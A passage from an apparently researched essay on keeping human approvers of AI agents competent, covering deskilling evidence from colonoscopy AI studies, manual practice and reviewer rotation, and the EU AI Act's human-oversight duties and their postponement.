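Even an approver with enough time has to be able to recognize a wrong decision. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to take over from it. An experienced operator who only watches gradually loses skill, and a newcomer may never acquire it. Yet the operator has to step in when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than routine work. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most operator training.

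This slow loss differs from the trouble people have just after a breakdown. Researchers attribute that trouble to poorer awareness of the situation, according to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. A good display might restore awareness within minutes, but it will not teach an approver how to read policies.

The best-known evidence of lost skill in people who work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths, and afterwards they used it for some examinations but not others. In the three months before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth,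 in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations done without AI, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

There are several other possible explanations. The study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, and it did not report how long doctors spent looking. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have found less. He also doubts that people with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń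 and colleagues describe their own study as a source of hypotheses in a reply published alongside *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

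| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before. For experienced doctors, the results don't rule out a drop of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a growth, while the Polish estimate was a drop of nearly a third. The AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors, so they may have paid it too little attention to become reliant on it. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice over the many months of the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

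The two studies also addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could be real but temporary. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors who worked both with and without AI and found no decline. That study was done at one centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

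The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse within months is weak. It is less relevant to people who spend years approving an agent's work, because the doctors in all these studies kept performing colonoscopies themselves, while an approver who never settles a claim loses much more practice.

### Periodic manual work and rotation

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice with the AI switched off and keeping separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. They present these measures as good management and did not test them.

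Laboratory evidence shows that manual work can restore attention. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored automated engine gauges during three half-hour sessions while doing other tasks. All groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Some people then controlled the gauges manually for ten minutes, and they caught significantly more failures after the automation resumed. Detection improved both when everyone in a group took over and when only those who had been monitoring badly did, so a company might need to interrupt only the reviewers whose catch rate has dropped.

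*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites this experiment, among several studies, as evidence that shifting work back to people improves performance and preserves skills. That claim goes beyond what the experiment measured, which was attention within a single set of sessions, not skill over months.

Manual work is cheap enough to try anyway. If each approver settles ten random claims a week by hand instead of checking the agent's decisions on them, the insurer pays about 150 dollars more per approver. If the agent also decides those claims, without its decisions taking effect, the insurer learns how often the approver and the agent are each wrong.

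Rotating reviewers, so that each checks for a short time and then does something else, seems to be a recommendation more than a tested remedy for people who oversee AI. Parasuraman and colleagues changed the task but kept the same person at the screen, so they didn't test rotation. Rotation could plausibly help, since people miss more failures late in a session, but a fresh reviewer may lack the context the last one had built up. An insurer could test it by rotating approvers in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how many planted errors they catch with and without rotation.

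### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring and education. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

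These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law took effect on 27 July. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment keeps the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An agent that settles claims for spoiled food would probably not count as high-risk, since the insurance uses on the list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

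Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum catch rate. Teaching people about automation bias is also a weak remedy by itself, since it only partly helped the students in Skitka's study. Even if a supplier warns overseers about the bias and gives them a stop button, most errors might still get through.

Critics fear that such duties shift blame to people who cannot do the job. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. An approver with 50 seconds per claim is in that position. If a bad payment causes a scandal, the record will show the approver's signature but not the decision to send one person 200 claims a day.

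The Act's text is a partial reply, because it places the duties on suppliers and on the organisations that use the system, not on the individual overseer. Passi and Singh propose a similar division of responsibility, asking suppliers to make agents' work easier to inspect and employers to give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent. The reply is convincing only if regulators and courts interpret "support" to include enough time for each case. An employer can gather evidence that overseers have enough time before anything goes wrong, by recording how long a real check takes, how many cases each person receives and how many planted errors they catch.
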